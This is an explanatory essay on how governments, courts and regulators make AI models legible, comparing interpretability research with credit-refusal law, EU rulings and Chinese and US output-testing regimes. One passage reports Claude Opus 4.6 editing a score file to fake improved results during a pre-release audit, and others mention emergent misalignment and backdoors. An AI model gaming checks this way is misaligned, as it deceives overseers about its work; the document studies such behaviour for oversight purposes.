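# Legibility of AI models to states and institutions, and its relation to legibility inside the model

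## Legibility to a state and legibility inside a model

In the study of government, legibility means how easily officials can identify a thing, describe it in standard terms, compare it with others of its kind and act on it. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word this sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which describes how states simplify what they govern so that they can count, tax and direct it. Scholars of AI policy have since applied the idea to AI models, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Computer scientists have a related concern. They want to know which processes inside a model produce its behaviour, and nobody yet knows this for most of what these models do.

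Institutional legibility is how easily a government, court, regulator or auditor can describe a model in terms it can act on. Internal legibility is how well people can identify which processes inside the model produce its behaviour. Institutional legibility may seem to require internal legibility, because governing a machine that nobody understands seems reckless. If it does, regulators have to wait for laboratory research or pay for it; otherwise, they can proceed with registers, tests and penalties.

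### The forest and the table

Scott opens his book with the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Treasury officials there mainly wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield each year. Foresters measured sample plots, sorted trees into size classes, calculated the volume of a standard tree, and drew up tables that let an official look up a district's yield without visiting it. They then changed the forests to fit the tables by clearing the undergrowth and mixed old stands and planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees of the same age.

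A crew with little training could count and fell such a stand, revenue became predictable, and the first crop did very well on soil that the old forest had built up. The loss took most of a century to show. Peasants had used the old forest for fodder, firewood, resin, medicinal plants and grazing, but the table recorded neither these uses nor the local knowledge that went with them. When foresters replanted spruce on the same ground, yields often fell, and storms and pests did more damage than they had in mixed woodland. By the 1880s, German foresters were themselves warning of disease and exhausted soil.

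Historians have objected that Scott's planners represented only one side of their profession, and that other scientific foresters argued for mixed stands because they expected them to produce more wood. This weakens the lesson a little, because counting timber did not require anyone to plant spruce in rows. The harm came from managing the forest by a table that left out the soil. Still, the case shows that officials ran a forest profitably for decades with hardly any knowledge of why its trees grew.

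The peasants had never found the old forest hard to read. MacIver proposes a correction to Scott's concept on this point in the blog post *Legibility as a relationship*. He argues that legibility belongs to the relation between a system and a particular reader, and that it measures how much work the reader must do to understand the system. He adds that power determines who does this work, so the weaker party learns the stronger party's terms. The correction also applies to AI, since a compliance form may suit a regulator perfectly and be useless to an engineer looking for the cause of a failure. The point about power applies less neatly, because a government can make the rules for a large AI developer, but the developer has most of the knowledge needed to write sensible ones.

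### Two lists of obstacles

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, card-fraud detection and credit scoring. A company or a state may keep a system secret. The people who want to examine it may lack the technical skill. And even a skilled reader with all the code may be unable to understand a machine-learning system, because of how it learns and the scale of its computation.

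In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and AI, takes up Scott's concept. She holds that AI systems of the kind Burrell described were "highly legible to the state" because each was part of a product or process that an identifiable business ran. A regulator worried about credit scoring could go to the bank. Many of those systems were neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers), and nobody could say how they reached a particular answer. They were still legible to the state because they had a narrow purpose and a known owner. That legibility did not guarantee good government, and Hadfield also recalls the alarm over alleged bias in software that American courts used to assess defendants seeking bail.

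Hadfield argues that large language models disrupt this arrangement for three reasons. The first is that they are general-purpose. A bank's scoring model only scores loans, but there is no apparent limit to what people may build on a general-purpose model, so a state may need to regulate the model itself, just as it regulates electricity as well as the appliances that run on it. The second is that scientists don't yet understand how they work. When an aircraft's autopilot fails, engineers can trace the failure to code that a person wrote. A language model's rules come from a training process of hundreds of billions of steps, and the results can surprise the people who ran it. Hadfield gives the example of a model that researchers trained further on insecure computer code. It produced insecure code, but it also began advising users to deal with marital dissatisfaction by hiring a hitman.

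Hadfield's remaining reason is secrecy. Regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against public science, but trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements deny them access to the most advanced models. Even companies that release a model's weights often hide the data and methods used to produce them. Hadfield concludes that most of what governments know is what companies have chosen to disclose.

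Burrell's and Hadfield's lists both include secrecy. Burrell's scale of computation and Hadfield's missing science are roughly the same difficulty, described ten years apart. Lack of skill appears only on Burrell's list, and generality only on Hadfield's. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, addresses only the shared difficulty of scale and missing science. It cannot overcome secrecy, because a method for reading a model's internals does not help someone who has no access to them. It may even increase the skill required. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe that people outside the field rarely adopt its methods, which require deep knowledge of model internals and specialised software.

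Generality is a slightly harder case. A full account of how a model computes its answers would not show what thousands of firms will do with those answers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, hopes that researchers will one day be able to look inside a model and list the dangerous knowledge it contains. That would narrow the problem somewhat. Hadfield's remedy, a national registry of the most capable models, does not depend on such tools.

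### Weights, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token that might come next. The weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine how the layers combine their inputs. The activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input. Anyone who holds the weights can print out all of these numbers, but the printout alone doesn't explain how the model arrives at its output.

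Early researchers looked for single neurons, the smallest units of the network, that matched single concepts. They found some in image models. Amodei recalls a car detector that responded to wheel detectors firing below the car. In language models, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. This is possible because a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are active at once.

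A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector *x* and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of learned directions *f*, choosing from a stock far larger than the number of neurons:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths *a*, none of which may be negative. The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero on any given input, so only a few directions are used to reconstruct it. Researchers then collect passages on which a direction is strongly active and check whether they share a concept. If they do, the direction is called a feature, a pattern of activations that corresponds to something people can name. Amodei mentions a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic's staff found more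 than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and used another AI system to write many of the labels. Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more, in which case most of them have not been found.

A feature that is active when a concept appears might still have no effect on the model's output. Researchers test this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature and watching how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

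### From Dallas to Austin

Interpretability research is "mechanistic" when it seeks the actual causal steps behind a model's output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a clear small example. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly produced "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

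Lindsey and colleagues first built a replacement model, a copy in which 30 million features replace part of the original model. For this one prompt, they traced which features promoted which others, grouped related features by hand, and drew the result as a diagram. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

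A diagram of a copy is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named the capital of a different state. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas pattern with a California pattern taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

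That last result is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step for the state. It is about as good as evidence in this field gets, but it covers only one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that they published the successes, and that even in those cases they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model does not match the original exactly, and the differences go into error terms that nobody can interpret. It also reuses the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them.

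### What newer tools can read

The same study found, more surprisingly, that the model sometimes planned a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model did no planning in the other half or their tool missed it.

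A technique of July 2026, the Jacobian lens, gives its readings directly in words. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) retells for lay readers. Take the activation *h* at some layer and nudge it slightly. The nudge passes through the later layers and shifts the final one, both at the current word and at the words after it. A Jacobian is the table of all these small effects. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts:

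J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in h)

Multiplying an activation by *J* and passing the result through the model's output step gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. The averaging filters out how the model uses a concept in one particular context and keeps its general tendency to mention that concept.

The researchers tested the lens much as Lindsey and colleagues had tested their diagram. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered "8". Partway through the computation, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". In four prompts about France, replacing the France pattern with the one for China changed the capital, the language, the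 continent and the currency, which suggests that several processes use one shared representation. This is why the title uses "global workspace", a term from a neuroscience theory about a small channel that many parts of the brain can read. The researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

Anthropic estimates that this workspace holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers deleted its contents, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. So researchers in 2026 can often read some of the concepts a model is using as it works through a problem, but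 they cannot read the whole model, and the absence of a worrying word does not show that nothing worrying is there.

### Who can look

All these methods need white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. Most users have only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read replies, and so do most outside researchers when they study a company's best models. Orgad and colleagues point out that worry about powerful proprietary models motivates much interpretability research, yet outsiders lack white-box access to those models. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and *J-Space*, an independent walk-through on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries a small example on a model with public weights. This tests the technique, but nobody outside Anthropic can use it to check what the company reports about Claude unless the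 company gives them access.

White-box access does not make a model's internals legible either. To use the weights, a regulator would also need computers, tools and people trained to interpret the readings, and might still know nothing about the training data.

### From mechanism to decision

Something inside a model normally affects what a government does only after several steps. A researcher reports a finding about an internal mechanism, a developer includes the finding in a report, and officials fit it into an official category and make a decision. Each step makes the information easier for the next reader to use but loses some of it.

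One of Anthropic's examples shows the start of the chain. In a scenario from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". At the sentence where it decided on the edit, the lens showed "realistic", which Anthropic takes as a likely sign that it intended to make the data look plausible. The finding reduces an enormous pattern of numbers in the network to two words and an interpretation. The interpretation is open to doubt, because a model that internally classified the edit as manipulation and a model that set out to manipulate might produce the same reading.

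The developer chooses which findings to report, usually in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A summary has less room than a scientific paper for the prompts on which a method failed. In its discussion of catching misbehaviour, Anthropic's lay account covers the lens's faults in half a sentence, while the paper describes several of them. This need not be in bad faith, but an official who reads only the short version will trust the lens more than its makers do, and cannot rerun the test without the weights.

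Official categories lose more detail by design, because they have to be set before a case arrives and fit every developer. Orgad and colleagues write that policymakers rely on system-level summaries of fairness or compliance. A pattern that was active while one model edited one file is not such a summary. To enter the official record, it has to be reduced to something like "passed" or "failed", which leaves out the prompt, the strength of the signal and the researchers' doubts. The result resembles the timber table and is useful for the same reason, since an official can use it to compare fifty models.

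The decision then reduces the remaining information to a few outcomes. An agency approves or refuses, fines or does not fine, and treats a model just over a threshold the same as one far beyond it. Orgad and colleagues have a good test of whether anything from the start of the chain has reached the decision. They count an action as a result of interpretability only if people would not have taken it without the finding. The successes they collect are a small fraction of the literature. They attribute much of this to researchers' incentives, because researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone could use it. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

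An official can also fill in a category without the first two links, using the developer's name, the amount of computing power used in training, or the model's score on a test of its outputs. None of these requires anyone to know what happens inside the model between "Dallas" and "Austin". The Prussian treasury managed its forests in a similar way, using good figures for timber but having none for the soil.

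## Loan refusals and the legal duty to give reasons

When an American lender refuses a loan application, federal law entitles the applicant to know why. The lender's duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s statute against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a neural network makes the decision. A lender that uses a model must therefore give reasons for the model's decision on a particular application, which sounds like a requirement for internal legibility.

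### What an American lender must disclose

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or report that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

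*Comment for 1002.9*, an official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explains how much detail a reason needs. Reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender cannot leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for instance, instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender must write "age of automobile", even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

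The duty therefore concerns which inputs mattered, and a conventional credit model takes a fixed list of inputs that the lender knows. The commentary treats human decisions the same way. When a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed, but the lender doesn't have to explain the officer's thought process. If an application passes the automated score and an officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. Public agencies that use AI face a similar question, but the rule for private lenders is unusually detailed.

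In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars that applied this duty to newer technology. The law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* summarises the first as confirming that creditors that use complex algorithms, including AI, in any part of a credit decision must still give applicants a notice. The second dealt with the proper use of the bureau's sample refusal forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) advises consumer lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

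This left Regulation B and the official commentary in place, and the duty to give accurate, specific reasons still has no exception for complicated models. A lender that cannot identify the factors behind a refusal has the same problem it had in 2022. But applicants have lost the regulator's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, and lenders are probably under less pressure to comply.

### A ten-euro phone contract

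European law states the duty more abstractly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". That phrase could mean almost anything from a one-sentence explanation to the source code. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

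The operator had refused the contract to the customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her finances as inadequate. Although Dun & Bradstreet had only produced a score, the court had already held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

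The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK an explanation, but the company claimed trade secrecy. In 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with a refusal over ten euros a month. When she tried to enforce the court's decision, the City of Vienna concluded that the company had already told her enough.

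She went back to court, where the judges asked an expert what she would need. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

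The CJEU did not adopt that list. It held that CK could demand an explanation, in clear and plain language, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that the complexity of the calculation did not release the company from this duty. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to satisfy it. For profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

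The judgment as a whole is hard to read as granting a right to internal legibility, although one passage, taken alone, seems to do so. It refers to a "genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism involved". But the court rejected a full account of the steps as an answer to CK, and such an account is about as close to the mechanism as anyone can get. Anyone who can run the model can work out how its result varies with the data, without knowing how it computes that result. The court was mainly concerned with CK's right to express her view and contest the decision, and to use that right she first had to understand the reasons.

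The words "actually applied" meant that if Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, the company had to explain the difference. CK could not easily check for a difference herself. The court therefore requires a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied customers access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

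This introduces a second reader with more expertise and stronger powers, since the GDPR also lets authorities obtain any information they need for their work. An expert could check a formula with a few factors by hand. Given the weights of a large neural network, the same expert would probably run the model on altered data instead.

### Article 86 and its start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's guide for such organisations, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the system's developer must supply the information they need but does not have to answer requests from the people affected.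 Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that systems that evaluate an individual's creditworthiness are high-risk. A lender could also meet the duty to explain without describing the computation inside its model.

The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, like most of the rules on high-risk systems. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for credit scoring and other listed uses to December 2, 2027. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so unless another provision postpones it, the right has applied since August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies not to assume that every deadline has changed.

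A lender could reasonably reply that Article 86 does not apply until December 2027, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. An applicant can safely rely on the right only from then. Until then she can still rely on the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves unaffected, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

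### Dividing up the lost points

These rules leave lenders to work out how to extract reasons from a complicated model. One common method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, who may earn more together than separately. In lending, the method takes the gap between a refused applicant's score and that of a reference applicant, and divides it among the pieces of information about the refused applicant. The result is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision.

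Suppose a lender approves applications that score 60 or more. The refused applicant has high debt and a short credit history, and she scores 40. A reference applicant with low debt and a long history scores 80. To divide the 40-point difference between debt and credit history, the lender runs the model on two invented applications. One combines her debt with the reference applicant's long history and scores 70. The other combines her short history with the reference applicant's low debt and scores 75.

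Start with the reference applicant and change the debt first. This costs 10 points, and changing the history as well costs another 30. In the opposite order, the history costs 5 points and the debt then costs 35. The Shapley value of each factor is the average of its costs in the two orders:

debt = (10 + 35) ÷ 2 = 22.5

history = (30 + 5) ÷ 2 = 17.5

With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. Let *L(S)* be the points lost when the inputs in the set *S* take the refused applicant's values and all the others keep the reference applicant's. If there are *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

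φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ L(S ∪ {i}) − L(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The shares always add up to the total loss. Each extra input doubles the number of mixed applications. Twenty inputs would require more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

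Debt is the main reason so far. Now suppose the lender compares the same refused applicant with a second reference applicant, who has more debt and a shorter history than the first and only just passes.

| | First reference applicant | Second reference applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's own score | 80 | 60 |
| Score with the refused applicant's debt | 70 | 55 |
| Score with the refused applicant's history | 75 | 45 |
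| Score with both | 40 | 40 |
| Lost points due to debt | 22.5 | 5 |
| Lost points due to history | 17.5 | 15 |

The main reason is now her short history, although neither she nor the model has changed.

A lender could honestly give either answer. For scoring systems, the CFPB lets lenders choose reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The two reference applicants in the example correspond roughly to these two groups. Lenders can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. With only two factors, a lender would probably disclose both. With dozens of factors and room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison can determine which factors the applicant hears about.

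A complete description of the mechanism would not settle whether 22.5 or 5 is the right figure for debt. In the first comparison, high debt alone removes 10 points and a short history alone removes 5. Having both removes a further 25, which the Shapley method splits equally between them. This is a reasonable convention, but someone who followed the computation inside the model would find a penalty for the combination and nothing that determines how much of it belongs to debt.

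The kind of answer the CJEU suggested avoids this division. If the refused applicant kept her own debt but had the first reference applicant's credit history, she would score 70 and pass. With the second reference applicant's history, she would score 55 and still fail. Both statements are true whichever reference group the lender prefers. The lender can verify them by running the model, but it still has to choose which one to put in the letter.

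### When explanations disagree

Besides the problem with the reference applicant, some of the invented applications may describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and a model's score for such a person means very little. A dishonest lender can also exploit this if its software can distinguish the invented applications from real ones. The lender can have it score real applicants by a forbidden factor and invented ones by an innocent one, and the explanation will then list the innocent factor.

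Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, warn that post-hoc explanations can mislead people and make them too confident in a model they do not understand. They did not measure this effect. They also cite a 2023 study which found that laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts relied on how well it matched their existing knowledge. If loan officers behave like those experts, they would have trouble catching a false reason that sounds plausible, as "short credit history" does for almost any refusal.

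Looking inside the model would not necessarily settle the matter. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results incomparable.

Interpretability researchers face a difficulty like the lender's. In activation patching, a standard technique, they run a model on an altered prompt, insert some of the activations from the original prompt, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. The altered prompt plays the same part as the reference applicant. Lan and colleagues point out that the choice of altered prompt can change the outcome, and that a different measure of success can reverse the ranking of the important components.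 This evidence gives little support to the hope that interpretability would supply the single correct reason for a refusal letter, although it does not come from credit models and a mechanistic explanation may be useful for other purposes.

### Models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to replace black-box models with ones that people can follow from the start, such as a decision tree or a scorecard that adds up points. Ramachandram and colleagues recommend this wherever performance allows. They think rule-based models may suit financial risk scoring, because the data are structured and the regulatory demands are heavy. Free text is much harder to handle this way, because a phrase in a written statement might reveal someone's nationality even if no column records it.

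In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, Kenny and Shah (2024) tried to restrict a language model to permitted concepts and measured how this affected its performance. The model had to decide fault in car accidents for a global insurance company. From 150,000 written statements, they assembled a set balanced between cases where the insured driver was not liable, partly liable and fully liable. They used BERT, a language model from 2018 that classifies text well but does not hold a conversation.

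An expert chose eight concepts, including whether each driver was liable and whether each had taken defensive action. Two outside firms marked passages that expressed these concepts in another 2,000 statements. For each concept, Kenny and Shah averaged the model's internal representations of the marked passages into a prototype, or typical example. Given a new statement, the system compared every sentence with every prototype, kept the best match for each concept, and weighted those matches to reach a verdict. The expert decided whether each concept counted for or against each verdict, and training could change the size of a weight but not its sign.

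The original BERT model was right 68.68% of the time, and the restricted version 60.75%. On a public collection of beer reviews, accuracy fell from 84.16% to 77.41%. The average loss was 7.34 percentage points. The restricted system's strongest concept matched the human label for 45.9% of the marked insurance passages. By comparison, the two firms agreed with each other only 61.2% of the time, even when Kenny and Shah counted it as agreement if one firm's marked passage contained the other's.

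In some of Kenny and Shah's less successful variants, the model read each sentence in the context of the whole statement. One such version with human labels reached 66.28% accuracy on the insurance data, not far below the original, but its strongest concept was right only 19.77% of the time. A similar version beat the original on beer reviews, with 85.05%, but matched the labelled concept in only about a fifth of cases. (Kenny and Shah attribute that score to models without human labels in their text, but their results list it for one with them.) Accuracy fell most when the concepts best matched their names. A regulator who saw only the list of permitted concepts and the accuracy score could easily prefer a system whose concepts don't match their names.

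Kenny and Shah also asked eight of the company's claims adjusters to judge eight statements each, four of them with the system's help. The adjusters took about 110 seconds per statement with help and 123 without, with wide margins of error. The statistically significant result came from comparing the five people who had become faster with the three who had become slower, but sorting people by their change in speed would be expected to produce a difference. Only one adjuster made a mistake, so the pilot could not show whether the system improved anyone's judgement. Kenny and Shah acknowledge that it also could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction shown beside it.

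BERT was already old when Kenny and Shah used it, so their experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable. In 2025, Ramachandram and colleagues advised regulators that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict when one considers the whole process of building a model, but they did not base this advice on repeating Kenny and Shah's test with a newer language model.

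For an ordinary loan, a lender can often use a scorecard instead of a neural network. A scorecard is about as legible inside as a model can be, but the main reason for a refusal still depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose a scorecard gives the refused applicant 20 points for debt and 20 for credit history. Applicants just above the pass mark average 25 for debt and 35 for history, so compared with them, she falls further short on history. All applicants average 45 for debt and 35 for history, so compared with that average, she falls further short on debt. The CFPB's commentary permits both comparisons.

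Either reason is still useful to the applicant. If the letter cites her credit history and the lender's file omits an old account, she can have the file corrected and apply again. If it cites her debt, she may find that the lender has counted a loan she has already repaid. To contest the refusal, she needs a reason that is true of her application and specific enough to check, and American and European law are both meant to give her one. She does not need to know how the model combined her debt with her history. But because she sees only her own letter, she cannot tell whether the lender is turning down too many people from one neighbourhood, even if every letter is accurate.

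## Testing outputs against official lists in China and in US procurement

Officials can judge a whole model by asking it a long list of questions and counting the acceptable answers. This needs only black-box access and produces a score they can compare with a pass mark. China uses this method for AI services that companies offer to the public. The United States has adopted part of it for the language models that federal agencies buy, but without an official list of questions or a pass mark.

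### How a service gets its filing number

China already has registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots, as Hadfield notes, while the United States has none specifically for AI. (Her proposed registry would require disclosure but no particular tests.) The Chinese procedure for generative AI covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider applies through its local cyberspace office and completes the filing with the national office, the Cyberspace Administration of China. An app that just calls a model already on file needs only local registration.

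Providers must complete this filing before a public launch, according to the think tank CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, which gives a total of 611 filed services in November 2025. By October 31, 2026, the total had doubled to 1,245, and there were 955 registered apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's November 2026 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*.

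One of the new services, Xiaomi's phone-based miclaw, completed its filing in September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). The national standard that supports the filing procedure took effect in November 2025 and shows what a provider such as Xiaomi has to prepare. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

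The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, and false and harmful information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, which matter for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

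Xiaomi would start with the training data. Before collecting from any source, a provider samples it, and if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use that source. It samples again after collection and filters everything that remains. The provider also needs three banks of questions. The main one has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, so that a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive question. The third bank must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The provider updates all three banks at least once a month.

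The standard's reference methods then set these samples and pass marks:

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, judged by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, judged by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
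| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90% applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a filter placed after the model should not improve a bad score. On a phone, the service also needs a security module that checks outputs against a list of keywords and updates the list whenever the phone is online. Once the filing is complete, the service must show users a model name and a filing number, but it does not have to show the scores.

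A model can meet an overall pass mark while failing every question on one risk. The main bank needs only 50 questions on incitement to subvert state power. If a model answered all 50 unacceptably and made no other mistake, it would score about 97.5% on a bank of 2,000. The refusal test has the same weakness because it needs only 20 questions on each risk, or 4% of its 500. Regulators could easily fix this by setting a pass mark for each risk.

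The requirement in the standard that comes closest to the inside of the model is that providers regularly inspect for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Assessors check the provider's technical plans and inspection records, but do not have to examine weights or activations themselves.

### What American agencies ask vendors for

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the order was aimed particularly at diversity, equity and inclusion. That December, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out how agencies should apply the order when they buy language models.

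The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

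An agency must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. It may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, which the memo suggests for public-facing models. The additional items include system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A Chinese developer would have much to report under that last item. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

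An American official mostly reads the vendor's account of the model, while a Chinese assessor scores a sample of its answers. A provider in China needs the filing to offer a service to the public, whereas an American company can sell a model that breaks both principles to anyone except a federal agency. The US rules also exempt national security systems and do not bind agencies that use a model under a free open-source licence.

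Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and new contracts must let them end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter that applies the principles to its own purchasing. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

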